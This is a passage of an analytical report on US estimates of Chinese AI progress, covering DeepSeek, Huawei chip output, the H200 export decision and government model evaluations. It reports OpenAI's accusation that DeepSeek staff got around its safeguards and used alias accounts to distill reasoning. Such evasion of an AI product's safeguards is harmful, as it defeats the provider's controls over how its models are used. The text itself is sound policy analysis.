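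It fits the White House much less well. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan says he met the leaders of all the frontier labs, as well as investors, academics and technologists who were sceptical of AI. OpenAI's team was also briefing officials directly. But at least one of these companies had the same blind spot as the government, so more meetings with it would have reinforced the mistake.

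Different contacts might have helped officials. Zegart and a colleague looked up the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers and found information about 201. More than half had never trained outside China, and only 49 had spent time in the United States, most of them for just a year. American professors would have known few of these people personally, so they must have followed DeepSeek mainly by reading its papers. An official could have learned the same things from a graduate student who read the papers every week.

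Langan Riekhof and Lin also describe a failure of imagination. They argue that China watchers did not consider that engineers who lacked the best chips might look for another approach. Engineers had tailored software closely to hardware for decades, but the skill went out of fashion while chips kept getting cheaper and faster. Observers came to assume that better hardware was always the answer.

However, DeepSeek's approach was fairly conventional. The French company Mistral had released a mixture-of-experts model in late 2023, and OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked. DeepSeek followed both examples with great skill. Its chips were also quite advanced, and officials knew about them. Heim says the regulators realised within a month that they had set the connection-speed limit wrongly in 2022, but took a year to correct it.

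Officials and many experts could therefore imagine clever software making up for slow connections, but they lacked a good estimate of how much it could do so. This would explain why the V3 report made so little impression in December. Readers who thought the H800 was a badly crippled chip took the cost table for a boast or a mistake, while those who understood the communication problem could see how DeepSeek had solved it. Michael Kuiken of the US-China commission was right when he said in May 2025 that export controls naturally push engineers to find alternative solutions, but this was much easier to say after R1.

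The Cipher Brief's main explanation is that the intelligence agencies devote most of their people and collection to traditional security threats and too little to economic and technological competition. A hedge fund's AI lab would not have been a high priority, which could well explain why no spy agency studied DeepSeek closely. But the article also argues for giving economic and technological intelligence more money and authority, and outsiders can't check how the agencies divided their effort. The explanation also doesn't account for the silence of the White House staff who worked on chips and AI every day, since they could read a public report without help from the intelligence agencies.

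Finally, the surprise may have been mostly among investors. The White House said nothing notable about DeepSeek when V3 came out or in the week after R1, and its statements came only after share prices had collapsed. Meyer describes the administration as apparently blindsided "like investors". Much of what looked like official shock may have been politicians' ordinary reaction to a trillion-dollar loss and a frightening headline. Sputnik, too, had alarmed the public more than the officials who followed Soviet rocketry.

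The market can explain why the alarm came on 27 January, but not why so many informed people had thought China was years behind. Schmidt had given up that belief in November, before the market reacted. Economy and Mulligan were also surprised by what a Chinese lab could do, not by share prices. A poor understanding of efficiency accounts for the mistaken belief better than the other explanations do, and also for the two opposite overreactions that followed. The shortage of contact and the military priorities may have made it less likely that anyone would correct the mistake.

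Langan Riekhof and Lin count R1 as a strategic surprise because it overturned the assumption that China could not produce globally competitive AI. Zegart calls it a "near miss", which seems more accurate because R1 matched a model that Americans already had, and the government had time to learn from it before falling behind.

### The House committee's report

In April 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek. It opens with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the American lead was about three months, not 18 months as some claimed. The executive gave no method, and a low estimate suits anyone who wants Washington to act against Chinese competitors. But the estimate was closer to the gap between the releases of o1 and R1 than the two or three years people had been quoting a year earlier.

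The committee made four accusations, and its evidence for them varied in quality:

| Finding | Main evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The app sends Americans' data to China | DeepSeek's own privacy policy, and code on its login page linked to the state-owned company China Mobile | The committee had not confirmed how much data reached China Mobile |
| The chatbot censors its answers | Tests in which it altered or suppressed 85% of answers on politically sensitive topics | Few, since anyone could repeat such tests |
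| DeepSeek "highly likely" distilled American models | A letter from OpenAI and meetings with other companies | The accusers are competitors and have not published their records |
| It uses tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips | An estimate by SemiAnalysis | Many of the chips were legal when Nvidia sold them |

The findings on data and censorship concern the app and have little to do with how DeepSeek caught up. On distillation, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee added that the employees had bought dozens of accounts under aliases. OpenAI could see its own logs, so its account deserves some weight. Its other argument, that R1's phrasing resembled that of OpenAI's models, is weaker. By 2024 the internet was full of text written by ChatGPT, and any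 lab might have trained on it by accident. Distillation could have saved DeepSeek time, but it can't explain the engineering described in the V3 report.

The estimate was that DeepSeek had 60,000 chips: 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. That is about 30 times the number that trained V3, which is another reason not to treat $5.6 million as the cost of building the lab. High-Flyer had bought its A100s before the controls, the H800 was legal until October 2023, and the H20 was still legal, though the committee was urging the government to restrict it. Only the H100s must have reached DeepSeek illegally or been used through a data centre abroad. The committee suspected smuggling through Singapore and cited the fraud case there involving servers shipped to Malaysia. If the estimate is right, the downplayers were partly correct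 about hidden chips, but DeepSeek got most of its compute through gaps in the rules.

The committee recommended more money for enforcing export controls, limits on the H20 and on renting chips remotely, and a ban on Chinese models in government. It also called on the government to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise". It wanted security agencies to monitor China's progress toward AGI by identifying the companies, researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks that mattered most. They should also include AI in war games and draw up contingency plans. (Later proposals went further in changing how agencies work with outside experts.)

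The list of things to watch is sensible, but it does not mention published papers, where most of the evidence about DeepSeek had appeared. The committee also described the government's efforts to prevent surprise as "piecemeal" without examining how they had failed in this case. None of its four findings covers which officials had heard of DeepSeek by December 2024, whether an agency had assessed V3, or who had read the assessment. As a congressional committee, it could have asked for those answers in a closed session, and it was much better placed to get them than any outside researcher.

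## Estimates of Huawei's chip output and the decision to sell Nvidia's H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites an unnamed source who said Trump had concluded that this carried less security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee that had reported on DeepSeek eight months earlier, thought officials had misread Huawei. Four days after the announcement, he asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for a briefing on the "evidence and analysis" behind the decision.

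The H200 was the most powerful AI chip the United States had approved for export to China. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, helped design the export rules as a national security official. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he writes that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could legally sell there, and nine times the limit in the rules.

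### Counting Huawei's chips

Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. Production stops if Huawei runs out of either. Because each chip has two dies, counting dies as chips doubles the estimated output.

The lowest estimate came from the Commerce Department, and later accounts disagree about who gave it. It first appears in Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*, the transcript of a Senate hearing on 4 June 2025 that dealt mostly with subjects such as weather forecasting, fisheries and broadband. Senator Coons mentioned a Financial Times report that China was making fewer than 400,000 advanced chips, and Lutnick replied, "probably closer to 200,000". Eight days later a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls,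 whether this was the government's formal figure. Kessler confirmed that the government put Huawei's capacity for 2025 "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips, according to Zafar, in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. So both men said it, Lutnick in passing and Kessler as an official assessment. (The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) credited Kessler in a letter that July, and the same House Select Committee credited Lutnick in August.)

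Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Kessler warned against taking "a false sense of security" from the figure, because China was catching up quickly.

SemiAnalysis, which had also estimated DeepSeek's chip stocks, thought 200,000 was far too low. Its September report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimated Huawei's output at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Most of the difference came from a stockpile of Ascend dies that Huawei was still using up. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made more than 2.9 million of these dies, which reached Huawei in violation of export controls.

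Huawei also had a stockpile of foreign memory. In December 2024 the United States announced controls on advanced HBM, and in the month before they took effect Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China. SemiAnalysis counted 13 million stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each, and expected this supply to run out around the end of 2025. China's own memory maker, CXMT, could produce perhaps two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Without smuggled memory, Huawei's output would therefore fall in 2026, a year in which it could have exceeded five million chips if memory were unlimited.

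Commerce and SemiAnalysis may partly have been counting different things. Moolenaar's August letter describes the 200,000 chips as what Huawei could make "indigenously", which would exclude chips with dies from TSMC. But Kessler's answer, as Zafar quotes it, was not limited to indigenous production, and SemiAnalysis thought the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could by then make far more dies than 200,000 chips would need.

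Nvidia gave the government a report of its own in 2025 while asking for permission to sell to China. The Wire China reviewed the report, which included estimates that Huawei had sold between 200,000 and 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell one million in 2025. Nvidia expected SMIC to have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, when it would be producing 50,000 a month. Nvidia also expected several million of the weaker 910B by 2027.

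White House officials reportedly accepted a much higher figure. According to the Bloomberg story quoted in Moolenaar's letter, their decision took account of estimates that 910C production would rise to "a few million" in 2026.

McGuire published his estimates just after the decision, with a median case and a deliberately high one. In 2026 Epoch AI made the most detailed estimate so far by working out how many chips each of Huawei's sources of memory could support. The main figures are:

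| Source | Date | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department (Lutnick, Kessler) | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | – | Runs the export controls, which a low figure makes look effective |
| Nvidia's report to the government | 2025 | 1 million | 50,000 910Cs a month by the end of the year | Wanted permission to sell in China |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs without foreign memory | Sells chip research, and urged stricter memory controls |
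| White House officials, as reported | By December 2025 | – | "A few million" 910Cs | Were deciding whether to allow the sale |
| McGuire | December 2025 | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 1 million (high case 2 million) | Helped design the controls |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | None obvious |

If Epoch AI is right, Nvidia's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output was a quarter too high, and the Commerce Department's was too low by a factor of four. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but its estimate was closer than that of the department that regulates it. McGuire's high case for 2025 now looks like the realistic one. He called it double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had published nearly the same number three months earlier. He says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which is close to the figure its September report gives for 2026.

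The estimate of a "few million" for 2026 is the outlier. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips that year, only 430,000 of them 910Cs. It expects half, 750,000, to be the 950PR, a new chip that Huawei designed to work with slower memory because it couldn't get enough HBM. The other 320,000 would be a related chip, the 950DT, a quarter of them with smuggled memory.

It isn't clear where the officials' number came from. The closest figure in Nvidia's report is the forecast of several million 910Bs, but that is for a different chip and a later year. An estimate based on how many dies SMIC might make, ignoring memory, would also be in the millions, as it was in SemiAnalysis's hypothetical case. Both sides of the argument often confused dies with chips. Nvidia's report cited a Reuters story about a stockpile of two to three million TSMC-made "chips", and Moolenaar, arguing the opposite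 case, also called TSMC's nearly three million dies chips.

### One system or all the chips

The other belief behind the decision was that Huawei had matched Nvidia's best system. A system is a group of chips connected so that they work almost as one machine, which requires fast connections. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 910C chips in 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 has 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. Officials found that the two performed equally well, according to the Bloomberg report in Moolenaar's letter.

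On paper they were being cautious. Epoch AI measures chips against Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, give the 910C a value of about 0.76 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 2.5. The totals are then:

CloudMatrix 384: 384 × 0.76 ≈ 292 H100s

NVL72: 72 × 2.5 = 180 H100s

Huawei's system has about 60% more computing power than Nvidia's, though each of its chips has less than a third of the power of an Nvidia chip. Global Neighbours' *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions* puts the system's computing power at almost double that of Nvidia's.

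Connecting so many chips at high speed was an engineering achievement, and Epoch AI thinks this is arguably where Huawei competes best. The extra chips use more electricity, but China has plenty. Moolenaar's letter quotes SemiAnalysis's statement that China "has no power constraints, just silicon constraints".

But Huawei decides how many chips to put in a system. Its planned Atlas 950 SuperPod has 8,192, so it would far outperform an NVL72 even if every chip were mediocre. Comparing single systems also leaves out how many each company can build. If Huawei had put all 800,000 of its 2025 chips into CloudMatrix systems, it would have had about 2,100 systems. Nvidia made about 4.5 million AI chips that year, and McGuire cites reporting that 80% were Blackwells, enough to fill 50,000 NVL72s.

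McGuire therefore compares the companies' total output of processing power. The table uses his high estimate for Huawei. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the processing power of the average Nvidia chip relative to the average Huawei chip.

| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, by number | By processing power | Nvidia's average advantage per chip |
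|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 18% | 5.3% | 3.4 times |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 4% | 7 times |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 2% | 20 times |

Huawei could make five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025 and still fall further behind Nvidia, because Nvidia's newer chips are much more powerful. Huawei's chips are barely improving, and the two it planned for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei made their dies smaller to reduce the chance of a defect in each one. The 910C relied heavily on dies from TSMC, while the new chips depend much more on SMIC, whose manufacturing process leaves more defects.

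The same arithmetic shows that the argument over chip counts mattered little. Huawei would have produced 1.3% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2025 if it made 200,000 chips, as the Commerce Department estimated, and 6.6% if it made a million, as Nvidia estimated. If the White House was right about 2026 and "a few million" meant three million, the figure would be about 6%, based on McGuire's numbers. An official could have accepted any of these estimates and still seen that Huawei was producing a small fraction of what Nvidia was, but would have thought Huawei was ahead when comparing single systems.

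McGuire's percentages rely on the manufacturers' own specifications and leave out other chip companies in both countries. He argues that correcting these weaknesses would widen the American lead. He has some evidence for this in the case of the specifications, since DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100 in practice.

A more serious limitation of comparing aggregate compute is that a country with 5% of the compute doesn't have AI that is 5% as good. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and Huawei makes many times that number in a week. Aggregate compute matters more for how many large models a country's labs can train at once, how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve. It was therefore much the better measure for deciding, in December 2025, whether to let China buy hundreds of thousands more chips.

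### The case for selling

Bloomberg reported that officials considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it everything and overwhelming Huawei. Selling the H200 was a compromise. Trump had already declined to allow the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China.

The administration argued that if Huawei already sold comparable systems and would soon make millions of chips, Chinese labs could get the compute anyway, and refusing them the H200 would mostly hurt Nvidia. It also argued that American companies would keep a lead of about 18 months, because the H200 was reportedly that far behind Nvidia's best chips. Lutnick was still making this argument in April 2026, when he told senators, "We are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance," according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese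 demand* (2026).

The administration also hoped to weaken Huawei. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) describes a plan, backed by David Sacks, to bring American competition into Huawei's home market. Chinese developers who bought Nvidia's chips would keep writing software for them, making it harder to switch later. Huawei would lose sales and the users whose complaints help a company improve its products. The US government would also take 25% of the revenue. The arrangement routed the chips from Taiwan, where they are made, through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff before they went on to China.

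This is a reasonable strategy against a rival that can supply its own market, but it depends on each H200 replacing a Huawei chip. If Huawei is already selling every chip it can make, Chinese companies will buy H200s in addition to Huawei's chips, and the sale adds to China's compute. So it did matter how Huawei's output compared with Chinese demand, rather than with Nvidia's production.

Evidence in December 2025 suggested a shortage of chips in China. Moolenaar's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity so that Huawei's orders came first. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of processing power that its own chipmakers could not produce in a single year until 2028 or 2029.

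The 18-month lead has the same flaw as the CloudMatrix comparison. It measures how old the chips are but not how many China would get, and a lab with a million slightly older chips has more compute than one with a hundred thousand new ones.

### The objections

In his letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar concentrated on aggregate compute, which he called "the single most decisive factor in advanced AI development". He wrote that CloudMatrix beat the NVL72 only by using more than five times as many chips, and that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power. He also noted that TechInsights, the firm that had taken apart Huawei's phone, had found parts from Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C. The chip was therefore poor evidence of what China could make on its own, and he doubted that China could produce it in quantity.

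Moolenaar was careful to credit Trump with the export controls, but his letter has some weaknesses. He says that Huawei was quick to promote the 910C as a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips, but his source is a Reuters story whose headline quotes Huawei's chief executive as saying the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements. A company that fears further sanctions does have reason to understate its achievements. The letter's main argument is sound, and any official could have made it without secret information, by dividing 384 by 72.

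Other critics blamed Nvidia. Gregory Allen, an expert on chip controls who supports them, told The Wire China that the company was trying to "scare U.S. policymakers" about Huawei. He said that having a lot of chips "is not a synonym for being competitive in the ..." Nvidia claimed in its report that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand," but didn't give a date or mention how much weaker Huawei's chips were.

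Lennart Heim, who had made the point about DeepSeek's costs, thought Nvidia's evidence weakened its case. The report relied on the stockpile from TSMC, but he argued that Huawei would hardly have gone to such trouble to get it if it could make that many chips at home. He also called two or three million chips "tiny" compared with the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs that the United States would produce in 2025 and 2026. Heim thinks there are good arguments against export controls, but that Nvidia was using technical terms to confuse people instead of making those arguments.

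Nvidia's report cited outside groups for its numbers, including CSIS, SemiAnalysis and several Wall Street firms, and contained no new modelling of Huawei. SemiAnalysis had used its own figures to argue that the export controls were working and that the government should tighten those on memory, but Nvidia used similar figures to argue for selling chips. An official who checked only the numbers would have found them credible and might have trusted Nvidia's conclusion too.

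A government can't easily avoid this problem, because the companies that know most about a rival's products usually compete with it or want to sell to its customers. The Air Force was in a similar position when it estimated the Soviet missile force. Washington also had its own Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips, which was low enough to cast doubt on the "few million". Nobody has explained publicly how officials arrived at a number at least ten times as large within six months. Production might have been about to rise sharply, but SemiAnalysis had published strong reasons to expect the opposite.

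### What happened to the chips

The plan to compete with Huawei in China ran into trouble within days. On 12 December Sacks, who had supported the policy, said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips." He based this on news reports, and said that Beijing had worked out the American strategy and preferred chips made in China.

The US government went ahead with the sales in January 2026, when it eased its licensing policy and began to review applications to export the H200 one at a time, subject to security conditions. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by July more Chinese buyers had American licences but deliveries were still negligible. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences. Buyers had to accept inspections, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales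 of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), but Kessler did not say whether any had taken place. FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the sales, argued that even small numbers of the chips would help China's military.

Beijing allowed the first H200 deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, wrote that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. If all ten companies with American approval had bought their full allowance, China would have gained about as much processing power as a million H100s provide, more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

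Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval. If the $2.4 billion covered all 600,000, Nvidia would have sold them for $4,000 each, a fraction of what such chips cost, so perhaps it had not yet counted most of them as sales.

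The administration had assumed that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the H200, and its critics misjudged Beijing too. McGuire had written in December that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, because a country so short of compute would want any it could get. Washington then offered the H200, which is six times as powerful, and Beijing spent most of a year keeping it out. A government that fears another American ban may accept several years of scarcity to build its own industry. McGuire understood the chips very well, but he couldn't work out from supply and demand how much scarcity Beijing would accept. American analysts had made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles when they assumed that Moscow would build as many as it could.

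China's policy did not end the shortage. In September 2026 Huawei postponed global sales of its AI chips because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). About a year earlier, Nvidia had told the government that Huawei could meet demand worldwide.

### Huawei's compute in 2026

Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 are close to what McGuire expected. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips with the combined processing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips with the power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would then make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide less than 4% as much processing power, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty. In the first three months of the year, Huawei sold 6% of the world's AI chips, or 3% after adjusting for their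 lower power.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on other measures. AI chips that run finished models spend much of their time fetching data from memory, so memory speed can matter more than calculation speed. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT will cost about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. The B300's memory is twice as fast, so a buyer would get about the same memory speed per dollar from either chip. This gives some support to the administration's fear that Huawei could win customers, at least among those who want to run models rather than train them. But Huawei can't make many 950DTs, because it is short of fast memory (HBM). If it uses only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

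Memory should become less of a problem after that as CXMT expands, and the weakness of Huawei's chips would then hold the company back more. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three or four years until at least 2030 if restrictions on the machines that make advanced chips continue.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its compute from satellite photographs. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much heat the buildings can remove, and so roughly how much power the computers inside can use. Blurred, coloured traces of fan blades indicated that the fans were turning. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips were probably in the racks.

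They concluded that Horinger had about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation, with compute equal to 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). That many 910Cs would make about 270 CloudMatrix systems, each of which would outperform an NVL72, but the central estimate for the site is only about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page that tracks the construction, projects growth to the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

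American officials could have commissioned a study like this in 2025, and an intelligence agency may have done so secretly. Horinger's first AI building was running by June of that year, with the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s.

### Did the estimate drive the decision?

If the Bloomberg source is reliable, officials compared several options, listened to opponents of the sale and looked closely at a Huawei product before deciding. They also withheld the Blackwell chips, which suggests that someone was weighing the risk. A government that only wanted an excuse would not have needed to do all this.

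But the administration began moving toward sales before it is known to have believed the "few million" estimate. It had banned the H20 earlier in 2025, and in July, a month after Kessler testified that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 chips, it announced that sales could resume. Patel and colleagues report that Lutnick said China would restart exports of essential materials in return. China had cut off supplies of rare earth minerals and magnets that American industry needs, so this was a trade deal that would have made sense whatever Huawei's output was. That same month, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that they no longer had confidence in the government's "rigorous, evidence-based" process for setting controls.

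The H200 decision also had reasons behind it that did not depend on how many chips Huawei made. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, had lobbied for months, Trump announced the decision after a summit with Xi Jinping, and the government would earn a quarter of the revenue.

Officials' later actions are perhaps the best evidence of their purpose. If they mainly wanted to take customers from Huawei, they should have reviewed the decision when Sacks said China was rejecting the chips. Instead, the government issued its new rule a month later. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Kessler had given Congress the lowest estimate of Huawei's output and warned that China was catching up. He may have changed his mind about Huawei,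 but it seems more likely that he was carrying out a policy.

The estimate of Huawei's strength probably did more to justify the decision to sell chips than to cause it. It may well have affected which chip the government chose, since the comparison with CloudMatrix gave officials a reason to think that selling the H200 was safe, but not that selling anything better was. If officials had had an accurate model of the field, they would have lost that argument for the sale, but they would still have had Huang, the trade talks and the revenue to consider.

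Under the existing process, officials could use the Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips in June and an estimate of "a few million" in December without having to reconcile them. In an August letter, four months before the decision, Moolenaar had proposed a way to make this harder. Commerce would set the limit on chip exports using a yearly assessment of China's chip capability and capacity in which the intelligence agencies had at least medium confidence. It would also use the assessment to estimate China's aggregate compute. The president could still have overruled the limit for a trade deal, but he would have had to say that he was doing so.

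## How governments began to measure the gap themselves, 2025 to 2026

Moolenaar's proposal concerned chips, but the administration had already ordered tests of Chinese models. In America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, it directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the models and publish the results. It also asked CAISI to track how widely people were adopting foreign AI systems and whether those systems had security flaws. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, so the department that runs the export controls would also measure how far behind China was.

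### The first evaluations

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first results, which came out on 30 September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1. Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

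That was fair for hacking but hardly fair for general knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and V3.1 scored 89%.

In December CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing lab Moonshot AI. CAISI called the model the most capable from China at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, though the improvement on one hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench, was fairly large, from 36.7% to 50.5%.

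In a May report, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Beijing company, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. At hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

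The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its own comparison that month, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, only on hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

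The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. That range understates the lag of V4 Pro, which did worse in the simulated attack than a model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

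Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the longer lag on the network attack as a sign that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well (*Import AI 465*). UK AISI was more cautious because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model had stopped because the model lacked hacking knowledge or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

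### How quickly the assessments appeared

Official assessments became faster, though not steadily:

| Model | Released | Assessment published | Days | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 | Capability, cost, security, censorship |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Capability, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 | Capability, cost |
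| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Capability, security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Hacking only |

The V4 Pro date comes from DeepSeek's announcement, as listed in Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again*. The September 2025 report also covered R1, released 253 days earlier. CAISI (2026) finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, so nine of that model's 31 days passed between the end of testing and publication.

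The two assessments that took a week were also narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) based the model's overall hacking score on one benchmark of 41 tasks, and the score had a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese model release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). All of these assessments took much longer. Faster ones would help defenders, who have to deal with a model as soon as anyone can download it. But even an assessment published on the day of release would come too late to warn anyone that the model was coming.

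### How item response theory works

CAISI calculated its figure of eight months using item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If two students take different exams, one easy and one hard, their marks aren't directly comparable. But if other students have answered questions from both exams, a statistician can work out how hard each question is, and from that how able each student is. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions.

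It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, measured on the same scale, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher. As ability rises further, the chance approaches 100% but never reaches it.

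A computer estimates abilities and difficulties, which nobody can observe directly, by searching for the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. The records for the V4 Pro evaluation covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal e^(ability − difficulty). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out:

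first model's odds ÷ second model's odds = e^(first ability − second ability)

The ratio is therefore the same for every task, easy or hard. CAISI then rescales the abilities, as in chess ratings, so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds.

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1260. A difference of 460 points gives 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14. (CAISI's report also says that 200 points triple the odds, which is a rounder figure and gives about 12.5.) So V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task are roughly 12 to 14 times lower. What this means in practice depends on the task:

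| V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

A user would barely notice the difference between the two models on routine work, but would find one useful and the other nearly useless on harder problems.

CAISI converted the gap in points into months by finding the American model at V4 Pro's level. This was GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, about eight months before V4 Pro. CAISI also fitted trend lines to the best models from each country, which gave roughly the same lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

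V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month, so the margin of error equals about half a month of progress. Using DeepSeek's benchmarks instead of CAISI's changes the estimated gap by six months.

### Which tasks to count

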